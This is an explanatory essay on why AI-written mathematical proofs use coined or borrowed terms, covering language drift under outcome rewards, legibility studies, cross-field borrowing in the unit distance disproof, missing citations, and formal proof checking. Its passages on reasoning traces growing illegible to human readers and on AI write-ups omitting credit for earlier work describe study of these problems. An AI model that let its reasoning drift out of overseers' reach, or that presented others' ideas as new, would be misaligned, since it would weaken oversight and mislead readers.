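
Nobody appears to have run this test on mathematical terms, but the Euclid experiment tested something similar for the choice of argument. *AI has its own style in mathematical proving* sorted each proof by how closely it followed the human argument. For 323 of the 465 propositions, all three of Claude Opus's attempts fell into the same group. The models' way of arguing therefore comes largely from training and the proposition, and much less from accidents early in the text. Their choice of words could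 be more accidental, because many names would work equally well.

### Training that ignores wording

*The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan* (2026), an essay prompted by the Navier–Stokes proof, predicts that AI systems will soon produce proofs that no human could understand in a lifetime. Its reason is that training does not favour readable proofs over unreadable ones. It argues that the reward that matters most in mathematics is the proof checker's verdict, which does not depend on clarity. The essay offers no measurements to support this, and developers can choose to score clarity too.

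Sullivan and Koller turned the argument into mathematics. They compare two ways of training a model. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate worked examples, including their wording. In reinforcement learning with an outcome reward, it scores 1 for the right final answer and 0 for anything else. Write π(z, y | x) for the probability that the model responds to a problem x with the reasoning trace z and the answer y. The expected reward on a problem is the probability of the right answer, which is

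π(y | x) = Σ π(y | x, z) π(z | x),

where the sum runs over every possible trace z. A trace affects the reward only through the answer that follows it, so two traces that lead to the right answer equally reliably are worth the same, however different their vocabulary.

Sullivan and Koller define language drift as the distance between the model's text and human text. If P(z, y | x) is the probability that a person would write that trace and answer, the drift is the average over problems of

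Σ P(z, y | x) ln [P(z, y | x) / π(z, y | x)],

a quantity known as the Kullback–Leibler divergence. It is zero if the model writes exactly as people do, and it grows as the model becomes less likely to write what people would write.

For example, suppose a problem has only two possible traces, one plain and one obscure. Both always lead to the right answer, so the reward is the same whichever one the model writes. People write the plain one 99% of the time. A model that writes it half the time has a drift of 0.64. The drift rises to 4.5 if the model writes the plain trace one time in a hundred, and to 13.6 if it writes it one time in a million.

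Sullivan and Koller give a general proof that a model trained with an outcome reward can drift without limit while its reward never falls. They gradually mix the original model with an imaginary one that always writes the least human-like trace followed by the best answer. Supervised fine-tuning does limit the drift, because a model that strayed too far from the worked examples would imitate them badly.

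These theorems are weaker evidence about obscure vocabulary than they seem. Drift measures any departure from the full range of human writing. It therefore also tends to infinity for a model that always writes the same clear solution, because that model never produces the other solutions people would write.

The same problem affects a third theorem, which states that any cap on drift also caps the reward a model can reach. People sometimes give wrong answers, so a model that never does has infinite drift, even if its prose is flawless. Sullivan and Koller acknowledge that the drift in this theorem can come entirely from the answers. They reply that, on a problem people can't solve, a correct answer would have to follow a faulty human-style trace, so its words would have changed meaning. But the model could write a new, correct argument in ordinary words, so the theorem does not show that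 models must give up standard vocabulary to get better at mathematics.

Sullivan and Koller state that outcome training allows a model to drift towards strange wording, since the reward ignores wording, but does not cause the drift. They cite evidence that reinforcement learning tends to find solutions close to what the original model would have written. They hypothesize that drift is a side effect of learning something new, because a model that has to develop unfamiliar ways of reasoning may develop unfamiliar language along with them.

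#### An experiment with school arithmetic

To test this, Sullivan and Koller trained three small models (1 to 1.5 billion parameters) on a standard set of grade-school arithmetic word problems. They trained each model five times with each of the two methods, for 30 runs in total. They then cut the traces short at various points and asked other models to guess the final answer from what remained, without seeing the question. They rated a trace as more legible the more often these guesses matched the original model's final answer.

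In the table, the legibility gap compares the two training methods at similar levels of accuracy. A negative number means the traces from reinforcement learning were harder to follow. The "outside readers" are three small models trained to follow instructions, including one from the Llama family and one from the Qwen family. "Sister models" are models of the same type given the same kind of training in a separate run.

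| | Llama | Gemma | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy before training, counting the first answer | 6% | 2% | 41% |
| Accuracy after supervised fine-tuning | 32% | 24% | 63% |
| Accuracy after reinforcement learning | 23% | 12% | 79% |
| Legibility gap, outside readers | −0.28 | −0.18 | 0.01 |
| Legibility gap, sister models | −0.15 | −0.14 | 0.39 |

Llama and Gemma could solve almost none of the problems at first, and reinforcement learning left their traces less legible than supervised training did. Qwen could already solve many of them. Its main fault was continuing past the answer and making up more questions, and learning to stop accounted for about two thirds of its improvement. Its traces were as legible after reinforcement learning as after supervised training. Sullivan and Koller had predicted this pattern.

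The last row suggests that each Llama and Gemma run developed its own dialect. If the runs had drifted towards a common one, sister models would have found each other's traces easier to read.

This is the only controlled experiment on the subject that involves mathematics, and its tasks are very different from research proofs. Three models are too few to show that novelty made the difference, since Qwen differs from the other two in many ways. The experiment also compares reinforcement learning with supervised training, which teaches a model to copy clean human solutions, so it doesn't show that reinforcement learning made the traces less legible than before.

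Low legibility doesn't necessarily mean odd vocabulary, either. After reinforcement learning, Llama still got more than three quarters of the problems wrong, so some of its traces may have been hard to follow because the reasoning was muddled. In one trace, it confused the price of a dog with the price of grooming the dog. Sullivan and Koller treat this as a shift in what the words refer to, but it could just be a mistake.

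### Illegible text in larger models

The traces of larger models contain stranger text, though much of it isn't coined terms. Sullivan and Koller reproduce a fragment of GPT-5's reasoning, found by the evaluation group METR, that includes the sentence "Ear illusions." It isn't clear what this refers to, and a term has to refer to something before anyone can learn it. The task was probably programming, since the fragment ends with a remark about code.

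Language mixing is a milder case. In 2025, DeepSeek's researchers reported that their reasoning model DeepSeek-R1-Zero switched between English and Chinese in its traces. According to Sullivan and Koller, the researchers found that penalizing this made the traces more readable but worsened the model's performance. Sullivan and Koller see this as support for their theorem about capping drift. They also note that bilingual people switch languages mid-sentence, so it's unclear how much of the mixing is drift. A Chinese word with its usual meaning is not a coined term, and anyone who reads Chinese can understand it.

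Obscure text might be useful to a model, or it might be a useless by-product of training. Jose's *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought* (2025) tested this by removing the illegible parts of traces from leading models. Sullivan and Koller report that performance fell considerably, so the models seem to have used information in that text. However, removing a passage also removes any ordinary steps mixed in with the strange ones. Sullivan and Koller also report that Zhu and colleagues (2026) used prompts to compress text until people could no longer read it, and that language models could still use it with little loss. This supports the idea that pressure to be brief can favour obscure text, since a model can use fewer words while losing little of the content.

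Newer models are not necessarily more legible. Anthropic's June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 reports about 2,900 investigations of each model. Two AI models, one of them Mythos 5 itself, set up test situations, and a third graded the resulting behaviour. Illegible thinking was clearly more common in Mythos 5 than in three other Claude models. The system card mentions "inscrutable shorthand" and gives an example in which Mythos 5, while checking whether someone had tampered with its experiment files, wrote the Chinese for "prove" in the middle of an English sentence. This example doesn't come from mathematics either.

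In *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026) collected 84,396 traces from 12 openly available reasoning models working on competition mathematics, graduate-level science and logic puzzles. They gave two much smaller models increasingly long portions of each trace and recorded how often the smaller models reached the right answer. Traces from more accurate reasoning models tended to help the smaller models less, with a correlation of −0.39 between accuracy and helpfulness. GPT-OSS-120B was the most accurate of the 12 but ranked second to last for helpfulness.

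The correlation is weak, and Kimi-K2-Thinking ranked first for helpfulness despite being among the four most accurate models. The correlation hardly changed when Roytburg and colleagues controlled for trace length. This is consistent with the idea that training on outcomes reduces legibility, but skipped steps would make traces harder to follow just as unfamiliar words would, and the study doesn't separate the two causes.

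*Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) suggests something similar. According to an AI judge, traces were more likely to contain concrete intermediate steps, explicit calculations and varied wording after supervised training. When the researchers instead trained models with extra terms in the reward, the wording of the traces became less varied. However, a model can narrow its vocabulary without inventing words.

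### The model fails to recall the standard name

During a derivation, a concept usually comes up as a condition that some objects satisfy, and the model has to recall the name from the condition. This may be harder than recalling the condition from the name. A model that can easily define "bipartite" might not notice that an awkwardly phrased condition on page 40 describes bipartite graphs, particularly if the derivation combines several fields. The model would then have to coin its own term. The best candidate for a mathematical example of this is the First Proof solution that relied on a "coloring criterion" and never mentioned the well-known conjecture it amounted to.

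Poor access to known results explains only a small part of the models' habit of working from first principles. If failed recall were the main problem, models should use standard material when given it. *AI has its own style in mathematical proving* tested this for theorems, though not for names. In one version of the experiment, GPT-6 Astra could look up the statements of theorems from earlier books of Euclid in a table. Its citations became only slightly more like those in the human proofs, by about a fifth of a standard deviation. Between 42% and 48% of them were still to definitions, postulates and axioms, a much larger share than in the human text.

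In the same study, when Claude Opus's argument differed from the human one, about 47% of the items that only Opus cited were ones the human proof relied on indirectly. For instance, where a person would cite a theorem, Opus might cite the definitions and earlier results behind it. In effect, Opus partly rebuilt known results instead of citing them.

The study suggests that people cite established theorems partly to save effort, while a model may treat every item on its list alike. The same could be true of names. If a model can redefine a concept in a few words, it has little reason to search for the standard term. In that case, it omits the term because it never looked for it, rather than because it forgot it.

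Standard names tend to describe concepts that people meet in standard proofs, so a model that takes another route may need concepts that have no name yet. Some of its coined terms would then be unavoidable. This might matter more in long derivations. In Euclid, Opus took a genuinely different route on 10% of the propositions with the shortest human proofs and 69% of those with the longest.

Deng's account also gives a reason to doubt that models know too few names. He told the University of Waterloo that Claude can draw on precise terminology from many communities, more than any one person is likely to know. Many of the words that had puzzled him turned out to be already in use in technical areas he knew less well. Some apparent inventions may therefore be standard terms that the reader hasn't met.

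A simple experiment could test whether a model coins a term because it can't recall the standard name or because it doesn't check for one. Researchers could give the coined term's definition to the same model in a new session and ask whether the concept has a standard name. If the model answers correctly, it had learned the name but didn't use it during the derivation. If it can't answer, it either never learned the name or couldn't retrieve it.

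### Agents that share notes

Large mathematical runs now involve many agents, and about 10,000 worked on the Navier–Stokes proof. Each agent can keep only a limited amount of text in its context, so agents send each other messages and summaries. These summaries are a likely source of undefined shorthand. An agent might define "the second budget" in its own working and then send another agent only the summary "the second budget suffices". The second agent receives the label without its definition, and the label can then spread to other messages and finally to the write-up.

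Artificial agents develop shared codes under some conditions. Sullivan and Koller describe a 2018 experiment by Mordatch and Abbeel in which simple agents that had to achieve goals together invented a language-like code out of abstract symbols. In 2020, Lazaridou and colleagues trained small language models to play games in which one agent describes something and another identifies it. The meanings of ordinary words shifted as the agents played. *Towards More Human-like AI Communication* (2023), a review of this field, describes "pragmatic drift", in which speaker and listener adapt to each other until the speaker's assumptions about what a message means no longer match a human's interpretation.

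In those experiments, training changed the agents as they communicated. Agents are not normally trained during a mathematical run, so a new convention can spread only through the text they exchange. But they are often copies of one model, so a label that one copy coins is likely to make sense to the others, and they may have little need to explain it to each other.

The evidence for current systems is a single anecdote. *Claude agents develop dialect in long tasks* (Blockchain.News, 2026) reports a remark by Ethan Mollick, an academic who writes about AI, that Claudish becomes more intense when several Fable agents work together for a long time. The article attributes this to the agents reinforcing each other's phrasing. But long tasks also give a single agent more time to accumulate jargon, and Mollick's remark, which isn't about mathematics, doesn't compare groups of agents with agents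 working alone.

No published study has observed a group of agents developing a shared vocabulary in mathematics. In the closest example, one of the answers that Jenne and colleagues collected used the term "core perimeter inequality" without defining it. The term referred to an earlier attempt at the same problem. Passing work between attempts can apparently leave readers with an unexplained term, but this example doesn't show that the attempts developed a common language.

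Material for a proper test already exists in detailed transcripts that Anthropic published from an attempt on the Riemann hypothesis. Claude spent a day and a half coordinating about 60 subagents, which carried out thousands of numerical checks and refereed each other's work. The run did not settle the hypothesis, but it raised the proportion of the zeta function's zeros proven to lie on the predicted line from 41.6% to 67.2%. Anthropic's description of the run doesn't mention any shared shorthand, but a researcher could use the transcripts to trace each new label from agent to agent and see how often its definition was lost.

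## Why do models carry concepts from one field into another?

The most plausible reasons why models' proofs bring in ideas from other fields are that models learn from texts in every field of mathematics and lose little by trying connections that a specialist would dismiss as unlikely. However, only one small study has compared AI and human texts on this point. In the best-documented cases, the borrowed words are standard in the field they come from, and readers struggle mainly because few people know both fields.

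### Borrowing a theorem, a method or a word

When a proof about geometry suddenly mentions "class field towers", it may be borrowing a theorem, a method or only a word.

When a proof borrows a theorem from another field, it uses the result unchanged. In *Accelerating Scientific Research with Gemini* (2026), for example, Google's model got past an obstacle in computational geometry by using the Kirszbraun extension theorem, from a distant part of mathematics. By this theorem, a map that is defined on part of a Euclidean space and never increases distances can be extended to the whole space without increasing any distance. The terms keep their exact meanings, so a reader can look up the theorem and check that its conditions hold.

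Borrowing a method means reworking another field's argument for different objects. The original theorem doesn't cover those objects, so the reader has to check every step again. Knowing where the argument came from can show the reader why someone would try it, but not whether it works in the new setting.

A model can also carry over only a word from another field, without its theorems or methods. AlphaEvolve called a step in a permutation problem a "Crazy Ivan", which is a term from submarine warfare. Looking up the term gives, at best, a hint of what the step does.

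### The unit distance problem

The best-documented example of borrowing is the disproof of one of Paul Erdős's conjectures. In 1946, Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. Points spaced one unit apart along a line give n − 1 pairs, and a square grid gives about 2n.

A finer grid gives more pairs of points at distance 1. In a large grid of points with whole-number coordinates, each point away from the edge has 16 others at distance √65, because 65 = 1² + 8² = 4² + 7² and each sum gives eight directions. Shrinking the grid by a factor of √65 turns these distances into 1, so n points form about 8n such pairs.

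The number 65 is 5 × 13. Multiplying it by 17, another prime that leaves remainder 1 when divided by 4, doubles the number of directions to 32. More primes of this type keep doubling it, but they also increase the distance, so the grid needs many more points. Balancing the two effects gave Erdős about

n^(1 + c/log log n)

pairs, where c is a constant. The term c/log log n shrinks to zero as n grows, and Erdős conjectured that no arrangement could keep the exponent above 1 by a fixed amount. The best upper bound, proved in 1984, is of order n^(4/3).

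On 20 May 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that an unreleased general-purpose model had disproved the conjecture. The model's construction gives at least n^(1 + δ) pairs for infinitely many n, where δ is a fixed positive number.

### How number theory enters the proof

Nine mathematicians rewrote the argument in a companion paper, *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026). They explain that the construction generalizes Erdős's grid. A grid point (a, b) corresponds to the complex number a + bi. These numbers, called the Gaussian integers, factor into primes much as whole numbers do. The new proof replaces them with the integers of larger number fields. A number field extends the ordinary fractions by adding solutions of a polynomial equation, and its degree measures how large the extension is.

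In the fields used here, each number has f complex coordinates, where f is half the field's degree. The proof takes the numbers whose coordinates all have size at most some fixed R and plots only the first coordinate of each as a point in the plane. The next step is to find "shifts", here meaning numbers whose coordinates all have size exactly 1. Adding a shift moves a point by distance 1, and the new point is still in the collection if the old one wasn't too close to the edge.

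Roughly speaking, this gives n = A^f points, each with B^f others at distance 1, where A and B are constants greater than 1. The number of pairs is then

½ × A^f × B^f = ½ × n^(1 + log B / log A).

The exponent stays the same however large f becomes. If A were 100 and B were 2, the exponent would be about 1.15. The real constants are much less favourable, but any B above 1 disproves the conjecture.

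The proof uses the pigeonhole principle to find enough shifts. It starts with a prime number, such as 101, that splits in the field into f pairs of factors. There are k + 1 ways to choose k factors from each pair, with repetition, so there are (k + 1)^f products. These factors and products are ideals, which generalize numbers, and ideals fall into h classes. At least one class must therefore contain at least (k + 1)^f / h of the products. Dividing one product by another in the same class gives a number, and dividing that number by its complex conjugate gives a shift.

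This works only if h doesn't grow too fast. Golod and Shafarevich's work provides infinite class field towers, which are sequences of ever larger fields where h grows at most exponentially with f. A large enough k then guarantees enough shifts.

The proof borrows known results about the towers, while its pigeonhole step is closer to a borrowed method. Jordan Ellenberg and Akshay Venkatesh had used a similar argument to study the classes themselves, but they needed only one number and cared about the exact size of its denominator. The new proof needs many numbers, and the size of the denominator doesn't matter.

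### What the companion paper added

Outside number theory, Hendrik Lenstra had also used these towers to build error-correcting codes, and Simon Litsyn and Michael Tsfasman had used them to build sphere packings. Those problems naturally involve many dimensions, while the unit distance problem is about the plane. One new element in the AI proof was letting the degree of the field grow without limit.

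Alon and colleagues simplified the argument. The model had used many different primes, which required balancing their number against the size of the field's discriminant, which limits h. After reading the proof, Will Sawin saw that high powers of a single prime were enough. The companion paper also uses towers with steps of degree 2 instead of 3, which slightly simplifies the notation. The complete proof takes a few pages and gives an explicit exponent of about 1 + 6 × 10⁻³⁸. Sawin then raised the exponent to 1.014 in *An explicit lower bound for the unit distance problem* (2026).

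The companion paper improved on the original with a shorter argument, an overview and an account of earlier work, none of which required a change of vocabulary. Both papers use "class field tower" and "split prime", which are standard terms in number theory. People had already used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to improve the original's exposition, so it wasn't raw output.

### A trick from ergodic theory

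A clearer example of a borrowed method is the trick that Roman Sauer recognised in two solutions from the October 2026 release. It replaces a manifold with what Sauer calls "a certain measurable foliated object", roughly a space divided into layers. The construction comes from ergodic theory, which studies the long-run behaviour of changing systems. Sauer told Proofs and Prompts that he had used it in a paper with Sabine Braun on a large-scale notion of curvature, and that Hannah Alpert had extended their work.

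The solutions to problems 207 and 335 draw on both papers. Sauer said the problems "could not be farther apart", which shows that the method is useful in unexpected places, but not that the model found the link to ergodic theory on its own. Sauer had already applied the idea from ergodic theory to geometry, so the model may have learned from his papers that it could be used in other fields.

### Why a model may cross boundaries more readily

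Thomas Bloom writes in the companion paper that to find the unit distance construction, a person would have had to spend a lot of time on the problem, seriously try to disprove a conjecture that most experts believed, think other number fields were promising, and know enough about class field towers to recognise that existing theory could complete the construction. Many people met one or two of these conditions, but very few met all four.

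Knowing number theory wasn't enough, because the first calculations looked discouraging. Sawin explains that the natural generalization is to choose one larger field and take more and more of its integers. This gives the same bound as Erdős's grid for any field chosen, so there is no obvious reason to try a sequence of fields. Jacob Tsimerman had briefly looked for a counterexample in fields of bounded degree. He had thought of letting the degree grow, but found it "a very scary dynamic" that often fails.

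The model was less deterred by the enormous degree, which its reasoning trace describes as "not just an annoyance but a source of possible counterexamples". Arul Shankar, who read the trace, reports that the model tried ideas from many areas of mathematics and spent most of its effort on counterexamples. Once it reached the crucial idea, it worked through the details methodically.

Timothy Gowers offers a way to think about this, based on the hints an expert would need to find a proof. If the hints take k bits to write down, an expert without them could try all 2^k possibilities. Adding the time t needed to finish the proof from the right hints gives a difficulty of about

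2^k + t.

Ten bits of hints would mean about 1,000 possibilities. That is far too many for someone who needs a month to explore each one, but may be manageable for a model. Gowers suspects that the unit distance proof needed only a short list of hints, because many of its ideas were already in the literature. He admits he is "speculating wildly". If he is right, models have the greatest advantage where a connection is surprising but easy to describe.

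Melanie Matchett Wood believes that the mathematicians who wrote the companion paper would have found a counterexample themselves if someone had brought them together to look for one and they had spent as long on the search as they did on the AI proof. Nobody had a reason to assemble that group. On this view, the model's advantage was that it had the relevant knowledge in one place and was put to work on the problem.

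Wood also points out that the success doesn't show how often AI systems have claimed proofs that were wrong. Failed attempts to carry ideas between fields rarely become public, so readers can't judge from the successes alone how often such attempts work.

#### Evidence beyond individual cases

*AI and Human Approaches to Mathematical Problem Solving* (Ding, 2026) compared public accounts of AI results on 11 problems with 58 human papers on the same problems. To measure how strongly a text connected different fields, Ding trained a classifier on other papers, using 28 features of their wording and structure. Given one text from a cross-disciplinary group and one from an ordinary group, the classifier scored the cross-disciplinary text higher about 85% of the time.

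For each problem, Ding subtracted the average human score from the average AI score and divided the difference by the standard deviation of the human scores. The AI texts scored 0.86 standard deviations higher on average, with a 95% interval from 0.17 to 1.46. They still scored higher on average when any one problem was left out.

This supports the impression that AI results draw on more fields, but the interval is wide, so the size of the difference is uncertain. The unit distance problem is one of the 11, so the study isn't fully independent of the best-known example. All 11 are also problems on which people had publicly reported AI success. If the usual methods in a field have failed on a problem, a solution is more likely to come from outside that field, whether a person or an AI finds it. A fairer test would compare AI solutions with human solutions to problems on which the usual methods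 had also failed.

Ding measured how texts present research, not how anyone found the results. Many of the AI texts were structured summaries, which might emphasize striking connections. But Ding also found a difference in the same direction for the five problems with complete original texts.

Broadly trained models differ in how often they produce unusual proofs, so broad training can't be the whole explanation. In *AI has its own style in mathematical proving*, GPT-6 Astra took a genuinely different route from the human proof on 161 of Euclid's 465 propositions, while Claude Fable 5.1 did so on 34. This suggests that unusual proofs depend on how a model uses its knowledge as well as how much it has. The propositions all come from one textbook, though, so the comparison doesn't measure how often models carry concepts between modern fields.

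### Why borrowed ideas are hard to read

How readable the unit distance proof is depends on who reads it, even among leading mathematicians. Daniel Litt, who knew about Golod and Shafarevich's construction, quickly convinced himself that the proof was correct. Shankar, a number theorist, thought it "quite well written up" and called it a very human proof. Gowers, who won a Fields Medal partly for work in combinatorics, wrote that he lacked the background in algebraic number theory to assess it in detail. Yet the unit distance problem is closer to Gowers's field than to Shankar's.

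To check a borrowed argument, a reader also needs to know more than what its terms mean. *Mathematical Discovery in the Wild* (2026), which used AI to work on open questions about Banach spaces, notes that a checker has to understand the definitions, the cited results and the local literature. Checking a proof that joins two fields takes either one person who understands all of this in both fields or two people who can explain their parts to each other.

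A borrowed word that keeps its old meaning, such as "class field tower", causes the least trouble because a reader can look it up. But it can still create the wrong picture. A combinatorialist is likely to imagine a lattice as a regular grid in the plane, like the one Erdős used. The new proof's lattice lies in a space with f complex coordinates. Once the proof keeps only one of those coordinates, the full set of projected points is usually no longer a lattice, because they crowd arbitrarily close together. The proof uses "lattice" correctly, but a reader who pictures a finer version of Erdős's grid will misunderstand the construction.

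Some words have different standard meanings in different fields. The computer scientist Henry Yuen encountered "resolvent" in OpenAI's account of a result about quantum games, one of the ten results from the summer. In operator theory, the resolvent of an operator A is the inverse of A − z for a number z. In logic, it is a statement obtained by combining two others. Yuen had trouble with the motivation for the proof rather than with the word. In comments reproduced in thezvi's *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, he said that the proof began where his own 2016 paper had stopped, then used techniques that operator theorists probably knew. He expected that checking the calculations might take an afternoon, but he couldn't see why anyone would have thought of the approach.

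To answer that question, Yuen needed an explanation of the method, which a definition of "resolvent" would not have provided. AI texts may lack this kind of explanation more often than anything else. Ding found that they scored 1.18 standard deviations lower than human papers on explaining methods, a larger gap than on connecting fields.

The hardest case for a reader is a borrowed word whose meaning has changed without warning. The reader applies the old definition, finds that a step fails, and can't tell whether the proof has an error or the word has a new meaning. None of the mathematicians who commented on the unit distance proof reported this problem.

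An unexpected approach can also make a proof easier to read. In spring 2026, GPT-5.4 Pro solved Erdős problem 1196, which had been open for about 60 years. Physics World's *AI-led solutions of Erdős problems spark debate over the future of mathematics* (2026) reports that people had followed Erdős in using probability, while the model took a different approach and its proof took up less than a page.

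### Known ideas without their sources

In August 2026, mathematicians accused OpenAI of presenting other people's ideas as new. The most direct complaint came from Stephen Miller of Yeshiva University and concerned OpenAI's new bound on how densely spheres can fill a space of very high dimension. The work relies on Cohn–Elkies functions, auxiliary functions that mathematicians use to prove such bounds, and applies the Mellin transform to them. This transform turns a function f into a new function of s, given by

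∫ f(x) x^(s − 1) dx,

where x runs from 0 to infinity.

In *Does the inability to perform simple literature/web searches really reflect "superhuman intelligence"?*, Miller (2026) objected that OpenAI presented this step as its first innovation. He and Henry Cohn had already used it in *Some properties of optimal functions for sphere packing in dimensions 8 and 24* (2016), which OpenAI did not cite. Miller was "deeply impressed" by the new bound itself. He suggested that either OpenAI had been careless or its system had absorbed the literature so thoroughly that it could no longer find the right citation.

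Scientific American's *OpenAI’s latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say* reported a similar dispute about another of the ten results, the construction of a non-sofic group (one that finite objects cannot approximate in a particular way). The construction's key step combined ideas from papers published in 2016 and 2019. Francesco Fournier-Facio of the University of Cambridge thought OpenAI's mathematicians had done their best to credit these ideas in the manuscript. He blamed the publicity, which originally included the claim that there had been no progress on the main result for any of the problems in at least a decade.

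OpenAI changed that wording. A spokesperson told Scientific American that the company took responsibility for the results' correctness and was "meeting the same standards generally expected of human mathematicians". The spokesperson also said it planned small updates to the paper. Miller wrote on 16 August that he still had no reply.

Unfamiliar terminology did not cause Miller's problem. "Mellin transform" is the standard name, and when Miller searched for it together with "Cohn Elkies", his 2016 paper was the first result. OpenAI could have found the paper with the same search.

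A new name would have made the source harder to find, just as "two-shored" makes it harder to find the literature on bipartite graphs. If the manuscript had called the transform a function's "scale profile", a search for that phrase would not have found Cohn and Miller's paper, and a reader who didn't recognise the formula might have thought the model had invented it. Miller would probably still have recognised the idea, because he had worked on it. Few other readers have, and a journal can't count on finding one of them as a referee.

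AI work on Erdős problems often misses earlier results. *From Solvers to Research* describes a public register with 57 entries in which AI worked without significant human help and nobody has found comparable earlier work. In another 24 entries of this kind, someone later found such work, so about three in ten of these 81 entries had a precedent. The survey also describes a project that examined 700 conjectures listed as open. Of the 13 that it counted as addressed, eight already had solutions in the literature. These figures don't show how often different terminology hid the earlier work. Erdős's problems are scattered across many sources, which makes results hard to find even when they use standard names.

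Models can help with these searches. *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025) reports that GPT-5 found published solutions to ten Erdős problems that a leading database had not marked as solved. This counts somewhat against Miller's suggestion that AI systems cannot find the right citations. A model can often find a source when asked, but it may not look for one while writing a proof.

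A model can also use a source in its reasoning and leave it out of the write-up. The companion paper credits Farshid Hajir, Christian Maire and Ravi Ramakrishna with important results on towers and split primes, and Victor Wang thinks the model's reasoning trace probably shows that it used their work. Yet Wood found that the AI paper did not properly reference closely related ideas in the literature. She notes that readers usually assume from a missing citation that the author didn't know the earlier work, which makes little sense for a model trained on so much of the literature.

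## How can a proof be correct if people cannot read it?

A proof is correct if every step follows logically from the ones before it, and a computer can check this even if nobody understands the argument. The choice of words doesn't matter as long as every term is defined and used consistently. People still have to read the statement of the theorem, because a proof checker can't tell whether it means what mathematicians take it to mean. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026 relied entirely on this division of labour. It consisted of 17 million lines of Lean code, with no paper for people to read.

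### Why definitions prove nothing new

Renaming a term leaves a proof valid as long as the new word replaces the old one everywhere and doesn't already have another meaning in the proof. Tao's *Lean Grimoire* (2026), a game that teaches logic, has a "fantasy mode" that relabels mathematical statements as "potions" and expressions as "scrolls". The player applies the same rules to reach the same conclusion.

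Writing out a defined term in full leaves a proof valid too, and logicians have a precise result about this. Start with a theory T, which is a list of axioms in some vocabulary. Add a new term P and a definition:

for every x, P(x) holds exactly when φ(x) holds,

where φ is a condition in the old vocabulary. The enlarged theory is a definitional extension of T. Every sentence that uses P is then equivalent to one that doesn't. Also, any sentence in the old vocabulary that follows from the enlarged theory already follows from T alone. In other words, the definition proves nothing new about the old notions.

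We can remove P from any proof that uses it by replacing each P(t) with φ(t), renaming variables if they clash. The axioms of T don't mention P, so they stay the same. The logical steps remain valid because the rules of logic work for any condition. The definition becomes "φ(x) holds exactly when φ(x) holds", which is trivially true. If the conclusion doesn't mention P, it also stays the same, so the new proof derives it from T alone.

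This works only for proper definitions. The condition φ can't contain P, or an author could define a number as "plain" exactly when it is not plain, which is a contradiction. An author who names a single object must also show that exactly one such object exists. "Let r be the real number whose square is −1" assumes something false, so a proof that uses it can reach any conclusion.

Replacing every defined term with its definition can make a proof enormous. Suppose an author writes 20 definitions, which might fit on a page. The first uses a basic notion twice, and each later one uses the previous definition twice. Written out in full, the last definition contains 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, copies of the basic notion.

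Misunderstandings of early definitions spread the furthest. Fully expanded, the 20th definition contains 2¹⁷ = 131,072 copies of the third. A reader who has the third slightly wrong misreads every copy, although the proof is still valid.

### The same proof in two vocabularies

A short theorem about graphs shows how little the logic changes when terms are renamed. The degree of a vertex is the number of edges that end at it. The theorem is that every finite graph has an even number of vertices with odd degree. For example, if the edges are AB, BC, CD and BD, then A, B, C and D have degrees 1, 3, 2 and 2, so two vertices have odd degree.

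The table gives a proof of the theorem in standard words on the left and in coined words on the right. The coined version is an invented example, not a model's output. In it, a graph is a "harbour", a vertex is a "berth", an edge is a "tether" and a degree is a "load".

| | Standard words | Coined words |
|---|---|---|
| Definitions | The degree of a vertex is the number of edges that end at it. | The load of a berth is the number of tethers that end at it. A berth is restless if its load is odd and calm if its load is even. |
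| Theorem | Every finite graph has an even number of vertices of odd degree. | Every finite harbour has an even number of restless berths. |
| Line 1 | Every edge joins two different vertices. | Every tether joins two different berths. |
| Line 2 | The degrees of all the vertices therefore add up to twice the number of edges, which is even. | The loads of all the berths therefore add up to twice the number of tethers, which is even. |
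| Line 3 | The even degrees add up to an even number. | The loads of the calm berths add up to an even number. |
| Line 4 | Subtracting this from the total shows that the odd degrees also add up to an even number. | Subtracting this from the total shows that the loads of the restless berths also add up to an even number. |
| Line 5 | A sum of odd numbers is even only if it has an even number of terms, so an even number of vertices have odd degree. | A sum of odd numbers is even only if it has an even number of terms, so an even number of berths are restless. |

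If you replace each coined word with its meaning, every line on the right becomes the matching line on the left. A mistake in one version would therefore appear on the same line of the other.

The version on the right takes much more work to read. A graph theorist would recognise the theorem on the left as the handshaking lemma and skip the proof, but would have to learn six words to recognise it on the right. Four of those words rename notions that already have names, while "restless" and "calm" at least shorten a phrase. Six words are manageable in a five-line proof, but a 200-page proof could have hundreds.

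### Three ways vocabulary can break a proof

Renaming is harmless only if each term has a definition, keeps the same one throughout and brings no assumptions with it.

Suppose the harbour proof used "restless" without defining it. A reader might guess that a restless berth is one with at least one tether. The theorem would then be false, because three berths in a row, joined by two tethers, would all be restless, and three is odd. Without a definition, the theorem has no definite meaning, so nobody can say whether the proof is right.

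A term's meaning can also change partway through a proof. Suppose the author later allows a tether to loop back to the berth where it started. By definition, a berth whose only tether is a loop has load 1. But line 2 counts each tether twice, which is correct only if "load" now means the number of tether ends at a berth. The two meanings agree when there are no loops, so the change is easy to miss. With loops, the theorem fails under the original definition, since a harbour with one berth and one loop has exactly one restless berth. Graph theorists avoid this problem by counting a loop twice in a vertex's degree.

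Finally, a borrowed word can suggest a property that holds only for its old meaning. Suppose an author calls (x − y)² the "distance" between the numbers x and y. Ordinary distances satisfy the triangle inequality, which says that a detour through a third point is never shorter than the direct route. The new "distance" from 0 to 2 is 4, but going from 0 to 1 and then from 1 to 2 totals only 2. A proof step that relies on the triangle inequality is therefore wrong. Readers may well overlook the error because they have accepted the same step for ordinary distances many times.

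Lean catches all three mistakes inside a formal proof:

- **Undefined terms.** Lean won't compile a file that uses an undefined name. An author could get around this by introducing the name as an axiom, so people who check a Lean proof also list the axioms it depends on.
- **Shifting terms.** Each occurrence of a name in Lean refers to one particular definition. An author who wanted to use both meanings of "load" would have to define two functions and prove that they agree, which is impossible once loops are allowed.
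- **Borrowed properties.** Calling a function "distance" in Lean doesn't give it any properties. The author would have to prove the triangle inequality for (x − y)² before using it, and no such proof exists.

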